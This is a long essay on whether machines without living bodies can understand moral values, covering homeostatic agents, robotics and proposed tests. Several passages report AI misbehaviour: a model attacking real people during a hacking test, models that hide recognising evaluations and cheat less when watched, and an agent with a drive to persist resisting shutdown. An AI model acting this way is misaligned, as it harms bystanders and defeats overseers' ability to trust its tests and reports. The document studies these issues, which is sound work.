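Suppose an agent has one internal variable, energy, with a set point of 100, and its drive is the squared distance from that point. At an energy of 60, its drive is 40² = 1,600. Food that adds 20 lowers the drive to 20² = 400, and the agent's reward is the difference, 1,200. The same food would take a companion from 30 to 50 and lower its drive from 70² = 4,900 to 50² = 2,500, a reward of 2,400. Because the distance is squared, a given amount of food is more rewarding to a hungrier agent, as it is to a hungrier animal.

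Keramati and Gutkin proved that an agent that maximises this reward also minimises its total deviation from the set points, provided that it discounts the future, meaning that it gives later rewards less weight. Without discounting, only the start and end points would determine the total reward. An agent that went from 60 down to 30 and then up to 80 would lose 3,300 and gain 4,500, for a total of 1,200, the same as if it had gone straight from 60 to 80 without starving in between.

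The method also covers needs that have not arisen yet. In one experiment that Keramati and Gutkin modelled, animals received a signal each day before an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the animals received the signal without the injection and overheated, because they had learned to warm themselves in advance.

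Nothing so far gives the agent a reason to feed anyone else. To supply one, a programmer can add the companion's drive to the agent's own, multiplied by a weight *w*:

*D*(total) = *D*(own) + *w* × *D*(companion)

Eating the ration still lowers the total by 1,200, and giving it away lowers the total by 2,400*w*. The agent therefore gives when *w* is more than one half. (If the programmer also multiplies the agent's own drive by 1 − *w*, so that the two weights add up to one, the threshold is one third.)

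The threshold depends on the agent's own hunger. An agent at 80 would gain only 400 by eating, so it gives if *w* is above one sixth. An agent at 30, as hungry as its companion, gives only if *w* is above 1, which means caring more about the companion than about itself. With *w* at 0.6, the agent shares its food at 60 and keeps it at 50. People often share less when they are hungry too, but no hospital would want a robot nurse that became less kind as its battery drained.

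### Agents that feed each other

Yoshida and Man tried this with agents that learn by trial and error in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), extending work they first described in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024). The simplest setting imitates an experiment in which capuchin monkeys passed food through a mesh. One agent has food and can eat it or pass it to its partner, which can only wait. Each agent's energy is either high or low. High energy has a one in ten chance of becoming low at each step, and the run ends if either agent stays low for ten steps in a row.

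Yoshida and Man compared four versions of the agent that had the food. The first had only its own drive. The second could also see the partner's energy level. The third could not see that level, but had the partner's drive added to its own with a weight of 0.5. The fourth could see the level and had the added drive.

Without the added drive, agents that could see their partner's hunger helped it no more than agents that could not, and their runs stayed short. Both versions with the drive learned to share food and kept both agents going for long periods. The version that could not see the partner's energy passed food constantly, apparently as a precaution, while the version that could see it learned to pass food when the partner was low. The same pattern appeared when the agent had to carry food along a corridor, and in an open field where two agents could rescue each other after accidents.

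In these trials the agent received its partner's energy level directly. Yoshida and Man also tested agents that had to infer it from the partner's "expression", a set of five numbers that depends on energy in a complicated way. The agent had access to both its own expression and its own energy level, so it learned how the two were related and then applied this to its partner. In the corridor, pairs in which the agent inferred its partner's energy this way survived for about 2,800 steps on average with the added drive and about 340 without it.

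These results illustrate the difference between knowing about a need and caring about it, which also separates the psychopathic offenders from other people. The agents' rewards help explain the results. In the cage, an agent rewarded only for its own energy has no reason to give food away, whatever it can see. The agents with the added drive help because a programmer put another agent's welfare into the quantity they try to reduce. If the programmer had left out the agent's own hunger and rewarded it for feeding its partner, the agent would have been more generous, even though it needed nothing itself. In the experiment with expressions, though, the agent's own need contributes something, because the agent learns from it what hunger looks like.

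Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, rebuilt the experiment with a much smaller controller that does no learning, so every step of its calculation can be inspected. In a single choice between eating and passing, the agent switches to passing once the weight exceeds about 0.91. When it passes, its energy ends at 0.54 instead of 0.79, and its partner's ends at 0.44 instead of 0.19. Cutting the link to the partner's distress, or feeding in a false reading of it, stops the helping and leaves the rest of the controller intact.

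Sanyal also made survival harder by raising the energy needed to live and move and changing how much energy food supplied. A weight of 0.25 was enough to produce a rescue in the easy version of the corridor, but no weight up to 1 was enough in the two harder versions. Sanyal says that none of this is evidence of empathy or consciousness, and that observation alone might lead to helping in a richer system.

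Other researchers hope that concern for others will develop without anyone programming it in. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, argue that it could grow out of vulnerability and mortality. An agent that can be permanently damaged has a reason to keep its options open, since every option it loses brings it closer to a state it cannot leave. It will be wary of irreversible actions, such as smashing a jar instead of taking off the lid. Other agents can widen its options by cooperating, so it has a reason to keep them able to act. And because it controls even its own body imperfectly, it may come to treat reliable partners as extensions of itself.

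This is a theoretical argument without new experiments, and the results from Yoshida and Man's open field give it little support. Feeding a stranded partner there could have benefited the helper, because either agent might be stranded later, but agents without the added drive never learned to help. The test was hardly fair, though, because each agent had an accident only about once in 2,000 steps, and the agents counted a reward 1% less for each step of delay. A rescue 1,000 steps away was therefore worth less than a ten-thousandth of an immediate one. Christov-Moore and colleagues have much longer time spans in mind.

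A harder case for Christov-Moore and colleagues is someone who will never be useful, like the confused man on the ward, who is neither reliable nor able to widen anyone's options. A robot that valued people as partners would have a reason to look after the surgeon, but much less reason to sit with the confused man at three in the morning. They also acknowledge that an agent with a drive to persist might resist being shut down. They reply that a powerful agent with no stake in the world may be even more dangerous, which is possible, but they offer little evidence for it.

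### Raising a machine

Skeptics also say that people acquire values by growing up among others. In 1950, Alan Turing proposed a similar upbringing for machines. He suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind rather than an adult's, and then educating it. He guessed that this education would take about as much work as a human child's. He noted that the upbringing could not be entirely normal, because the machine would have no legs and other children would make fun of it at school. He thought this need not matter much, because Helen Keller had received an education without sight or hearing.

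The best-known attempt to give a robot a childhood began in 1993 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Rodney Brooks and his students built Cog, a humanoid torso with cameras for eyes. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who worked with the team, expected Cog to go through a long artificial infancy. It learned to reach for things it saw and could turn a crank or play with a Slinky, but its abilities were still far below a toddler's when the project ended about ten years later. A sister project, Cynthia Breazeal's robot head Kismet, had simple drives for company, stimulation and rest, and looked sad when nobody paid it attention. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reviews findings that suggest the brain has a similar drive for company, keeping social contact near a preferred level as it does with food.

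Researchers in developmental robotics, the field that formed around such projects, try to reproduce particular stages of infancy. Asada describes one model in which a simulated infant starts with only pleasure and displeasure, and learns to distinguish happiness, surprise and anger as its caregiver responds to its expressions. In another, a robot's vision starts out so blurred that it cannot tell its own movements from someone else's. By the time its sight improves, it has linked the two, and watching someone else perform an action still activates the robot's own system for performing it.

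Pitti (2018), in *Ideas from Developmental Robotics and Embodied AI on the Questions of Ethics*, concludes that robots should learn ethical rules by living with people, imitating them and making mistakes, and that engineers should not write any of these rules in. Pitti accepts that a robot would sometimes fail while learning. Learning this way would address the complaint that language models never find out how their advice turned out, but it does not explain why the robot would mind having hurt someone.

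The children injured in infancy did not learn remorse from their attentive parents, which suggests that an upbringing works only on a learner who is ready for it. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who turned to AI safety, studies what makes a learner ready. In a series of essays on brain-like AI that he began in 2022, he divides the brain into two parts. One, which includes the cortex, learns almost everything from scratch. The other, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate circuits that determine what counts as good or bad, and so steer the learning. Byrnes thinks that human kindness depends on some of these circuits, and that these circuits are different in people with psychopathy, who grow up in the same society as everyone else.

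Byrnes proposes, among other things, finding out how the social circuits work and building their equivalents into future systems. But an innate circuit has no built-in information about what a friend looks like, or that the friend has just lost her job. Byrnes suspects that when someone thinks about another person's distress, the learning part of the brain briefly produces a faint version of the same feeling, which the innate part can detect and respond to. Yoshida and Man's agents do something comparable when they use their own hunger to interpret a partner's.

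Byrnes does not claim to have the full design, and he would not want to copy all of it, since people also have innate tendencies towards envy and spite. If he is right about the structure, acquiring human values depends on a certain kind of reward signal and the right experience. That does not obviously require a biological body, but it does require something more specific than the approval of human raters.

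### Capable robots without needs

Pitti wrote in 2018 that no robot could recognise a scene even roughly or grasp an object satisfactorily. Robots controlled by large models now do both. The Californian company Figure reported in September that its humanoids completed 56% of trials in 30 homes they had never been in (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). The tasks included tidying a living room, folding towels and making beds, and a trial counted as completed only if the robot finished the whole task.

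Shen and Du (2026), in *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials*, report that a household robot in Wuhan fetched bread, heated chicken in a microwave and served breakfast in under eight minutes. Its maker had put a first batch of 100 into household testing by June. Frandino (2026), in *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?*, describes a San Francisco company that is betting on humanoids for a cleaning service. The Economist's *Humanoid robots are coming—sooner than you think* (2026) suggests that humanoids may arrive in homes first.

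A general-purpose model can also run a robot without special training for the task. Grid Robotics' *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) reports that in an early evaluation OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra beat purpose-trained systems on many robot benchmarks. Grid Robotics recommends a design in which the large model interprets a request such as "bring the red cup", chooses the steps and checks the result. The model uses separate programs to grasp objects or plan a path, while a fast low-level controller keeps the body balanced. A separate monitor can stop the arm at once if someone gets in the way. Slow reactions and irreversible mistakes are still serious problems, and 56% is far from dependable housework.

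These robots still have no needs in any sense that matters to the skeptic, and the monitor stops the arm because of a safety rule. Astra learned mostly from human records before engineers connected it to a body, whereas many researchers in embodied cognition had thought a machine would have to learn from its own body before it could reason about the world in general. Figure's robots got much of their skill from data on people's physical behaviour. When the company trained their model without that data, they completed only 9% of the trials.

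### Shared foundations and alien goals

This order is awkward for Cruz, who argued in 2019 that a fully intelligent machine would need a body, and that having one would lead it to share the foundations of human morality. He names three foundations. Resources are finite, so agents have to choose between goals and take account of others who want the same things. Nobody can flourish fully without working with others. And everyone depends on tools, knowledge and customs that other people built. A machine living under these conditions would have to deal with questions of fairness, reciprocity and retribution. Cruz therefore expects the values of AI systems to vary no more than human values do.

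Cruz accepts much of the dependence premise and turns it into a reason for optimism. He argues against Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which allows a superintelligent machine to care only about counting grains of sand. Cruz grants that such a machine is logically possible, but he thinks Bostrom treats intelligence as just the ability to find means to ends and ignores the limits that a body and a shared world would put on any real agent. He uses dogs to illustrate a different view of intelligence. Parrots and dolphins beat them on many tests of reasoning, but Cruz ranks dogs second only to humans in open-ended intelligence because they respond to our emotions and find their way around our social world.

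Human history is a problem for this argument, because slave owners had bodies, scarce resources, partners and a rich inherited culture. Cruz concedes that people often act immorally, and claims only that machines would be aligned with us as we are with one another. That is not very reassuring, especially if the machines are more powerful than we are. His list of ways agents might settle a conflict over resources includes open conflict and deception. His foundations explain why any embodied agent must have some way of treating others, but not why it would treat them well.

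A machine could also share our world and still have strange goals. One that wanted to count grains of sand would need energy, tools and human cooperation, just as people do for their own goals. Bostrom predicts that almost any agent will seek resources as a means to its ends, and a robot with needs of its own would have one more reason to do so.

The systems of 2026 count against the first half of the argument, that general intelligence requires a body. Language models can now direct robots, do mathematics and write software, and they learned all this without needs and mostly without a body. Cruz excluded special-purpose devices, but that description hardly fits a model with such a range of abilities. He could reply that the models' mistakes about whose action to choose in first-person video show that they still lack the kind of intelligence he means. He also argues that a mind with goals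 too far from ours would not seem intelligent to us, but this protects his thesis by narrowing the meaning of "intelligent". If a machine with alien goals could run a power grid or design a virus, people would have reason to fear it whether or not they called it intelligent.

### Real needs and real suffering

A skeptic may object that none of these machines has real needs, only numbers in a program. If a programmer deletes the energy variable from one of Yoshida and Man's agents, the agent can carry on indefinitely, but nobody can free a person from thirst by deleting a line of code. The fact that a programmer chose the agent's set point doesn't strengthen the objection, because evolution chose ours. It matters more whether failure has consequences that the designer did not stipulate.

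In the open field, an agent whose energy falls too low can no longer move to find food, so hunger makes it harder to escape hunger, but only because it was programmed that way. A soft robot whose torn skin let water into its circuits would come closer to having a real need. Its owners could still copy its software into a new body, though. Christov-Moore and colleagues count an agent as mortal only if no outside reset can bring it back, so an engineer who wanted a mortal robot could not keep a copy. Even then, the robot might have needs it does not feel, like the beech tree in a drought. If Seth is right that feeling may require life, a soft robot might have to be alive in some sense before any of its needs mattered to it.

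If engineers did build a robot with real needs, those needs would probably differ from ours. The robot might dread damp and need no sleep, and a month switched off in a cupboard might not harm it, so it could struggle to understand why solitary confinement is cruel. Yoshida and Man's agents could read each other's expressions because both produced them in the same way. That similarity exists within a species but not between a robot and a patient.

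One reply is that vets can understand cows without having bodies like theirs, and that a robot could learn the particulars of human bodies from text. Its own needs would give it the starting point that Harnad thought a learner must have. Designers could also choose needs that overlap with ours, such as a need for company. This reply seems fair as far as understanding goes, but if most of what the robot knows about human suffering comes from text, its body contributes less than its builders hoped.

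The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger has moral objections to building such machines. In 2021 he called for a worldwide ban, initially until 2050, on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so. Nobody has a tested theory of which systems can suffer, so researchers could create suffering without recognising it. Because software is easy to copy, they could create a great deal of it. These experiments give an idea of the scale. Yoshida and Man trained the agents in the open field for 20 million steps per run, with 20 runs of each version, and the versions that never learned to share starved repeatedly.

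Almost nobody thinks that those agents suffered, since each consists of a small network and a few numbers. Defenders of the research can also say that parents knowingly have children who will sometimes be in pain, or that engineers could build in milder signals than pain. The comparison with parents is weak, because a parent does not usually have a child in order to study its distress. Milder signals might work, but the skeptic could then ask whether a machine that had never really suffered was still missing something. The moral objection becomes more serious as the research comes closer to success, because an agent that really felt hunger would suffer when the laboratory starved it. Running agents whose hunger is only arithmetic does them no harm, even millions of times, but it also does not produce a machine that feels anything.

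## What would count as evidence

An observation is evidence for one side only if that side expected it more than the other did. When Yoshida and Man's agents share food, one observer may see the beginnings of kindness, while a skeptic sees a program subtracting numbers. Both can explain the result afterward, so it does little to settle who is right.

Suppose a hospital manager thinks there is a 20% chance that the skeptic is wrong and a machine without a living body could come to grasp moral reasons, and act on them, as well as people do. Researchers then report a result that is twice as likely if the skeptic is wrong as if the skeptic is right. The manager doubles the odds from one to four to two to four, which raises the probability to 33%. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured how likely such a result is on either view.

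The same arithmetic applies if the result does not appear. Suppose the manager gave it a 60% chance of appearing if the opponent is right and a 30% chance if the skeptic is. The chances of it not appearing were then 40% and 70%, so its absence should lower her estimate that the opponent is right from 20% to 12.5%. Anyone using the experiment as a test has to count its failure as evidence as well as its success.

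By this standard, much of the favourable evidence about language models is weak. Both sides expect a network trained on a vast amount of human writing to know that straps frighten people, so a correct answer hardly changes the odds. Repeating a test also adds less evidence than it seems to. A second, independent result of the same strength would take the manager from 33% to 50%, but ten sets of tidy dilemmas share the same weakness, so together they count as closer to one independent result than ten.

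### Where the errors should fall

If moral understanding depends on a living body, a system without one should make most of its mistakes where bodily experience matters. It might misjudge how long a nurse can decently leave a patient in a wet bed, yet judge a broken contract well. More text and larger networks should not remove these mistakes, but a body with needs should reduce them. If moral understanding does not depend on a living body, the mistakes should decline with any training that supplies the missing information, whether from patients' diaries, nurses' corrections or video.

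People publish far more about contracts than about wet beds, so a model could do worse on wet beds because it has read less about them. A fairer comparison would use an equally little-discussed topic that has little to do with the body, such as what members of an allotment society owe one another when one gives up a plot. Models that do badly on both topics probably haven't read enough about either, but if they keep doing badly only on wet beds, the skeptic's point is hard to answer.

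Existing results fit neither pattern neatly. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) tested seven models on moral situations with an emotion added to the description. Positive emotions such as pride raised the models' ratings of how acceptable an act was, and negative ones such as fear lowered them, enough to reverse up to 20% of yes-or-no judgements. More capable models were less easily swayed despite having no body, as the opponent expects. But the dependence premise does not imply that a system without feelings would be too easily swayed by the mention of fear, so the improvement is only weak evidence against the skeptic's view.

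The word-association experiments support the skeptic more, because larger models' associations were not reliably closer to people's, though post-training seemed to cause part of the gap.

### Tests that could separate the two sides

One useful test would involve a harm that no training text describes. Suppose an engineer invents a headband that makes a patient dizzy whenever he tries to stand, and offers it to hospitals as a gentler alternative to restraint straps. Before any patient wears it, researchers describe it to a language model and to experienced nurses, and ask what would be wrong with using it on a confused patient. Healthy volunteers then wear the band for a night and report what was worst about it. They might say that a patient can at least see a strap and hate it, whereas the band would make him think something had gone wrong inside his head.

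If the nurses predict the volunteers' complaints better than the model does across many such inventions, the skeptic is more likely to be right. If the model does as well as the nurses, the skeptic is less likely to be right, though the result is weaker evidence if the model could have pieced its answers together from accounts of vertigo.

Researchers could also vary the details, as Joshua May's team proposes in UAB Reporter. The answer should depend on whether the man can take the band off himself, but not on whether it is blue. They could leave out an essential detail too, such as whether the dizziness stops when he lies down. Kilov and colleagues complain that existing tests do too little to check whether a model recognises that it needs more information.

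Comparing paired systems would test the role of need more directly. Researchers would build two robots with the same network, training text and body, and give only one of them internal conditions it must keep within limits. The other would receive equally complicated signals unrelated to its survival, so that extra information alone could not explain a difference between them. Both would then respond to cases about human suffering.

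Yoshida and Man came close to this design, but all their agents had needs of their own, so their experiment cannot show what having needs adds. A small controller like Sanyal's would make the comparison easier to interpret.

If the robot with needs gave better advice, that would support the skeptic's dependence premise. But because the robot's needs would be artificial, it would also count against her claim that simulated needs are no substitute for a living body. If the two robots did equally well, she could say that the needs were never real, so she should state before the experiment which needs would be real enough.

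Researchers can also alter a network's internal representations, such as the emotion representations that Sofroniew and colleagues found in Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar technique for moral concepts. In 14 models, strengthening or weakening the internal direction for one of five kinds of moral concern shifted answers to a questionnaire roughly in proportion to the size of the change. Answers about general values and politics also shifted. Answering a questionnaire is very different from making a decision about a patient, but the method could work for such decisions too.

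It would be revealing to weaken a model's representation of fear and then ask for its advice about the man on the ward. If its answer no longer identified him as frightened, the change would have removed information about his fear, as both sides expect. It would be more surprising if the model still described his terror correctly but stopped treating it as a reason against the straps, much as some people with psychopathic traits gave no weight to the fear of the man in the park. That would mean that a representation learned from text had served part of the function of concern, by making his fear count against the straps. To rule out general damage, researchers would have to weaken unrelated representations by the same amount and check that the advice stayed the same.

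A system's answers to questions are weak evidence of what it does when good behaviour requires it to give something up. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. During a test of its hacking abilities, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. In simulated reruns, it often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly.

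A skeptic expects this gap between judgement and conduct in a system that can state a reason without caring about it. Her opponent can answer that training rewards models for finishing tasks, and that people also do things they admit are wrong. The incident is some evidence for the skeptic's view, and it would be stronger evidence if the gap persisted after training designed to close it.

A longer test would be more informative. An agent that schedules night shifts in a nursing home might find that reporting its own mistakes lowers its score, and that nobody would notice if it stopped reporting them. If it kept reporting them honestly for several years, that would be some evidence that it gave weight to the residents' welfare and had not only learned what earns approval, although a firmly trained habit of reporting mistakes could produce the same record.

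The most demanding test is whether a machine can correct people. Until the 1980s, surgeons often operated on newborns with little or no anaesthetic, partly because many doctors believed that babies hardly felt pain. Researchers could train a network only on text from before 1980 and ask it about the practice. If the network merely reproduced the expert opinion of its time, its answer would support the surgeons. If its answer instead criticized the practice and gave reasons that later persuaded doctors, a skeptic would find it hard to call this imitation, but could still search the training text for nurses and parents who had raised the same doubts.

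Developers could also record where today's models disagree with most people and let people in 2050 judge who was right. If those people side with the models, that would count as evidence only if they reached their view without the models' influence. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) cites evidence that leading models are now more persuasive than expert human debaters, so a model could itself persuade people to agree with it.

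### What spoils a test

Published cases tend to end up in the training text of later models, so the headband test would work only with inventions researchers had kept secret, and each invention could be used only once. May adds that psychologists designed the older moral tests to expose human biases and errors, so those tests may miss mistakes typical of machines.

Human raters introduce a different error because they reward style. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) compare the effect of fluent text to seeing faces in clouds. Coherent, emotional wording gives readers the impression of a mind behind it, even when they know a computer produced it.

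Questioning a model about its answer is one way to look beyond the answer's style. Henselmans and colleagues gave nine models 200 ambiguous dilemmas and identified the type of argument in each answer. They then challenged the model with the standard objections to that type of argument and had other models score the replies. The replies scored well above the minimum. But for every model whose reasoning the researchers could examine, sometimes only in summary, the justification used a different type of argument from the reasoning in at least 20% of the dilemmas. A good defence may therefore be weak evidence of what produced the answer.

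Models that recognise tests are harder to deal with. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts from a collection of 746, some from tests and others from real use, and asked which were which. The score is roughly the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones. Models may be less likely to notice a test when nobody asks them whether it is one.

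AI systems may also recognize that they are being tested without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness*, an analysis by the policy think tank IAPS, cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

Recognising a test would do little harm if models behaved the same way regardless, but the evidence on whether they do is conflicting. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behaved much the same when they said they were being tested. A newer model seems to differ. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) added one line to a task, saying it was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of runs instead of 34%, while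 its predecessor's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the experiment, which took a couple of days, very tentative.

Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 linked the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) objects that the company gave little or no estimate of whether and how much this awareness improved the model's behaviour.

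Suppose the hospital manager expects good behaviour in 90% of trials if the opponent is right and in 30% if the skeptic is. One instance of good behaviour triples the odds that the opponent is right, raising her estimate of that probability from 20% to 43%. But if even an uncaring system would recognise the test and behave well 80% of the time, the same observation raises her estimate only to 22%.

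When a model can recognise that it is being tested, tests of knowledge remain more reliable than tests of conduct. A model that recognises the headband case as a test could withhold the right answer, but to give it, the model still has to work out what is wrong with the headband. In tests of conduct, researchers can sometimes correct for this recognition by intervening inside the network. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. This method requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers of commercial models seldom have.

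### Human standards for machines

Even a test that no model has seen or recognised can be unfair. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe the error of assuming that a model that fails a test must lack the ability, when something else may have caused the failure. In one study, people beat language models at judging complicated nested sentences, but only the people had received instructions and practice. When given a few examples, the models did as well as people or better. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, question the wider assumption that researchers should evaluate models on benchmarks designed for people.

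The other error, which Millière and Rathkopf call mechanistic chauvinism, is to dismiss a successful method because humans do not use it. A network may add numbers by a procedure that no person would follow. Millière and Rathkopf think the network can add if its procedure works for numbers in general, but not if it has only memorised a long table of sums. The moral counterpart of that table would be a store of familiar dilemmas and the usual comments on them. A network that could work out what was wrong with one new device after another would have more than that, even if nothing inside it resembled the nurse's pity.

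A skeptic can accept this and still ask for more testing of a machine than of a nurse. People have long experience of when human concern is reliable and when it fails, for instance with strangers or at the end of a double shift. Nobody has comparable experience with an unfamiliar mechanism, and a few good answers do not show whether it will be reliable in other situations. The skeptic's demand is fair as long as some amount of testing could satisfy it.

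Millière and Rathkopf warn that the definition of an ability can include the material that carries it out in humans. A silicon computer then cannot have that ability as a matter of logic, and no experiment could show otherwise. The researchers recommend comparing people and models by their algorithms rather than their material. If Anil Seth is right that feeling may require life, this approach leaves out something real, but it would still be a sensible way to find out whether a junior nurse can trust a model's advice.

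### Claims that no result could change

Suppose a skeptic says that only a living creature can have true embodied understanding, and that she would deny it to any nonliving machine, however well it judged new harms and however long it behaved well. She may be right about what the phrase means, but then her claim that no such machine will have this understanding by 2126 follows from her definition and would hold for any other date. She also cannot cite models' errors with first-person video as support, because she would hold the same view if the models had made none. The only question left to forecast is whether engineers will build something she would call alive by 2126.

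An optimist makes the same mistake if he counts every good answer as understanding and blames every bad one on the wording, the camera or too little training. Any of these excuses may be correct in a particular case. He can test them by saying in advance which change would fix the failure, and then making that change.

Each side could also say what would change its mind. A skeptic might agree to give up the dependence premise if systems without needs matched experienced nurses on several years of unpublished harms, did no worse on cases about wet beds than on cases about allotments, and kept reporting their mistakes even when doing so put them at a disadvantage. Her opponent might agree to concede if several generations of models kept failing on the bodily cases after mastering equally obscure cases of other kinds, and a robot with needs then succeeded where an otherwise identical robot without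 them failed. None of these results would show whether a machine felt anything. A skeptic whose only objection is that machines do not feel would have to name some other observation that could change her mind.

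## Whether a hundred years is long enough

The 2126 date in the skeptic's conclusion matters only to skeptics who think the obstacle is engineering. Those who believe that only living creatures can understand values don't expect a nonliving machine to understand them by 3026 either. If the obstacle is engineering, a century is a long time, given that nobody had built an electronic computer in 1926.

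### Which skeptics need a deadline

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, make the boldest claim of permanent impossibility. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (first published in 2022), they argue that no machine will ever match the general intelligence of a human being, or even of a crow. Other authors see different obstacles, and time would remove only some of them.

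| | What stands in the way | Would more time help? |
|---|---|---|
| Landgrebe and Smith | Mathematics cannot model a living mind | No |
| Fjelland | Computers do not grow up, join a culture or act in the world | No |
| Purves, Jenkins and Strawser | Moral judgement does not reduce to principles | No |
| Seth | Feeling may require life | Only if engineers make something alive |
| Dreyfus in 1972 | Digital computers cannot simulate human needs | Yes, with different components |
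| Dreyfus in 2007 | A model of the human body is too hard to build | In principle |
| Man and Damasio | Present machines have nothing at stake | Yes |

None of them gives a date.

Landgrebe and Smith quote several milder skeptics, who are also vague about time. They say the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio believes nobody can teach machines moral judgement. But in a 2018 interview he denied a moral sense only to current AI and "the AI that we can foresee in the reasonable future", which leaves open whether AI could have one by 2126. Toby Walsh, another computer scientist on their list, was more specific. In 2017 he expected human-level AI within 30 to 40 years, and doubted only that a runaway superintelligence would follow.

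### A mathematical argument for "never"

Landgrebe and Smith argue that a machine as intelligent as a person would have to run a software copy of the human brain and nervous system. To write that software, they say, engineers would need a mathematical model that predicts how the brain and nervous system behave. But the brain is a complex system, and they argue that nobody can build such a model of a complex system.

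"Complex" here is a technical term for systems whose parts come and go and change their functions, and whose boundary with the surroundings keeps shifting. A steady supply of energy keeps the system from reaching equilibrium, and tiny differences at the start can grow into large ones. Landgrebe and Smith list seven such features and find all of them in the brain. By contrast, astronomers can predict an eclipse centuries ahead because it involves only a few bodies, which follow known laws and keep the same roles throughout.

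Landgrebe and Smith apply the same reasoning to learning from examples. A network works well on new cases only if they resemble its training data. Landgrebe and Smith think nobody could collect a representative sample of conversation or moral conduct, because both vary so much and keep changing. If they are right, a network trained on every recorded night on every hospital ward would still be unprepared for the next night.

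They compare a machine with human intelligence to a perpetual motion machine. They say overcoming the obstacle would take a bigger mathematical discovery than calculus, and they do not expect one.

### Matching a brain without copying it

The first step is the weakest. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2024) distinguishes emulating a system, which means following the same procedure in detail, from simulating it, which means getting the same results by any method. A pocket calculator simulates a child doing sums without copying how the child does them. Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's university, quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly," and thinks most AI researchers need only simulation.

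Rapaport also accuses Landgrebe and Smith of demanding perfection. A driverless car does not need a mathematical proof of safety if it has fewer serious accidents than human drivers. Landgrebe and Smith deny this charge, and answer that nobody can model even a foraging parrot well enough to build one. But engineers built language models without starting from equations for conversation. They wrote a training procedure, and the network learned how to predict text during training.

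Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, also argues that forecasters can build models that behave as hurricanes generally do, even though they may never be able to predict the minute a particular hurricane will reach land. Similarly, a machine has to give advice about as good as the older nurse's, but it doesn't have to predict what she will say next Tuesday. She can't predict the confused man's behaviour either, and copes by watching him and changing her mind.

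The claim that no adequate model is possible also lacks a proof. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Landgrebe and Smith cite this result to explain what they mean by mathematical impossibility but, as Rapaport complains, they offer no comparable proof. They show that known methods fail and point out that some great physicists expected no better ones. That is a reason for pessimism about the next few decades, but a much weaker reason to conclude that an adequate model will never be possible.

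The difficulty of modelling the brain, which Landgrebe and Smith emphasize, adds little to the case that machines cannot feel. If feeling depends on what happens in living cells, a machine could match the nurse's advice and still lack the fear and pity behind it. But parents produce new complex systems that feel without using any model. Simon mentions neural organoids, clusters of living nerve cells grown in a laboratory, as systems that people can make and that have the complexity Landgrebe and Smith describe. Whether anything less lifelike could feel depends on what feeling is, and the unpredictability of brains does not determine that.

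### Multiplying the chances

A reader can make the forecast by multiplying two probabilities: the chance that a machine could understand values without being alive, and the chance that someone builds such a machine by 2126 if it is possible. If she puts the first at 50% and the second at 80%, her forecast is 0.5 × 0.8 = 40%.

Another reader agrees about the pace of engineering but puts the first factor at 5%, so his forecast is 4%. If he became certain that by 2126 engineers would build anything that is possible, his forecast would rise to 5%, and no amount of engineering progress could raise it further. Moving the deadline to 3026 would also change it little. If the extra time raised the second factor to 99%, the first reader's forecast would rise from 40% to 49.5%, and the second reader's from 4% to just under 5%. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows how to measure the first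 factor.

The calculation so far leaves out machines that are alive. Suppose both readers think that, if life is necessary, there is a 10% chance that engineers will create a living machine that understands values by 2126. The first reader adds 0.5 × 0.1, which brings her forecast to 45%. The second adds 0.95 × 0.1, which brings his to 13.5%. Most of his forecast now depends on work in biology, so he should follow that work more closely than progress in language models.

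### What experts expect

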